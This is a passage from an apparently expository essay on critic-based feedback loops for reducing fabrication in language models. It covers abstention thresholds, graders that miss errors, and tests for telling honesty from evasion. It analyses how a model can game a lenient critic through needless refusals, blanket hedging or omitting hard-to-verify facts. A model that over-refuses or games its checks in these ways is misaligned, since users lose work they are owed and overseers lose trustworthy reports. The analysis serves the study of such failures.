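from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. For 75 per cent it is 3 points, though the paper's text gives 2.

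In the impossible task above, a fabrication has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the critic passes 2 per cent of refusals, fabricating is five times as likely to succeed as refusing. If it passes 80 per cent, refusing is eight times as likely to succeed. Changing the critic to pass more refusals therefore has some of the same effect as Kalai and colleagues' penalty, but it increases the reward for honesty rather than the penalty for errors.

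A penalty also needs a verifier that notices the errors. If the grader misses a share $m$ of wrong answers and gives them full marks, answering pays whenever

$$p > \frac{t-m}{1-m}$$

If the threshold is 75 per cent and the grader misses 10 per cent of errors, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 72 per cent sure, which is close to the intended rule. If the grader misses half the errors, the effective threshold falls to 50 per cent. This rule is harder to apply to long texts, because one brief can contain forty claims and a model may be sure of only some of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are too simple for such cases.

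### The risk of teaching evasion

Letting refusals pass easily makes the loop more honest on impossible tasks, but the generator may then refuse tasks it could do. Suppose a task is possible, and 80 per cent of drafts answer it properly while 20 per cent refuse. The critic is demanding and passes 40 per cent of the proper answers. If it passes 2 per cent of refusals, about 1 per cent of accepted outputs are needless refusals. If it passes 80 per cent of refusals, the figure rises to 33 per cent, which makes the loop much less useful on possible tasks.

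As in Waites's system, the corroborator would have to catch needless refusals, because the critic can't see the sources. If the corroborator blocked 90 per cent of them, they would make up about 5 per cent of accepted outputs instead of 33.

Hedging can be a less obvious form of evasion. A generator that can't support "visits rose by 34 per cent" might write that visits "may have risen by around a third". A lenient corroborator could pass this, although the folder supports it no better than the original claim. Kalai and colleagues count hedging, leaving out details and asking questions among the ways to express uncertainty, so each can be honest, but hedging is honest only if the reader can tell from it which claims to doubt.

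In practice, hedging is a poor guide to whether a model's answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for unhedged ones. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

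Some of the prompts in *Wrong with Confidence* left out information the model needed, such as which person or place the question was about. When models attempted an answer anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 cases. These models hedged too little to begin with, so some pressure to hedge more would be welcome. But a loop that added "may" to every sentence would make hedging even less informative.

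Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. A brief can pass every factual check by leaving out whatever was difficult to verify. In the RLAC experiment, for example, a model trained against a fixed critic wrote biographies with fewer errors, but also fewer correct facts, than a model trained against a critic that kept learning.

### Telling evasion from honesty

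A test of honesty needs the same request with adequate and inadequate sources, as with Waites's system. For the library brief, one folder would contain the attendance figures, and a second would contain the same files without those figures. The table shows what three invented sets of results would mean.

| Generator | Refuses when the figures are missing | Refuses when the figures are present |
|---|---|---|
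| Before feedback | 20% | 2% |
| After feedback that teaches honesty | 90% | 4% |
| After feedback that teaches evasion | 90% | 60% |

On the impossible tasks alone, the second and third generators look equally honest. With 100 tasks of each kind, the difference between 4 and 60 per cent would be unmistakable, but a difference between 4 and 8 per cent could easily be chance. The results should be judged by people who know which folder each draft came from, not by the loop's own critic.

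A third folder could contain partial evidence, such as minutes that mention "a rise in visits" without a number. The best brief would report the rise and say its size is unknown. Refusing outright would be too cautious, and giving any percentage would be fabrication. This folder matters because real assignments are seldom completely impossible, and a generator could do well on the first two folders by learning only when to give up.

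To measure omission, someone would list in advance the facts in the folder that a council would need, then count how many appear in each brief. If unsupported claims fell and the brief still covered the list, that would be a real improvement. To measure hedging, the annotators would mark which claims the brief qualifies and which the folder supports. Feedback that encourages honesty should concentrate the hedges on weakly supported claims instead of spreading them over everything, as feedback that encourages evasion would.

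Kalai and colleagues suggest another check for short factual questions. The tester asks the same questions with confidence thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent and compares how often the model answers and how often it is wrong. A model that responds honestly to its own uncertainty should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and its accuracy on those it answers should exceed the threshold. The refusal rate would stay about the same at every threshold if the model had only picked up a habit of refusing.

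The test could also include wrong feedback, as the coding experiments with faulty tests did. In some runs with the complete folder, the corroborator would report that the attendance figure has no support. An honest generator should keep the figure and point to the document that contains it.
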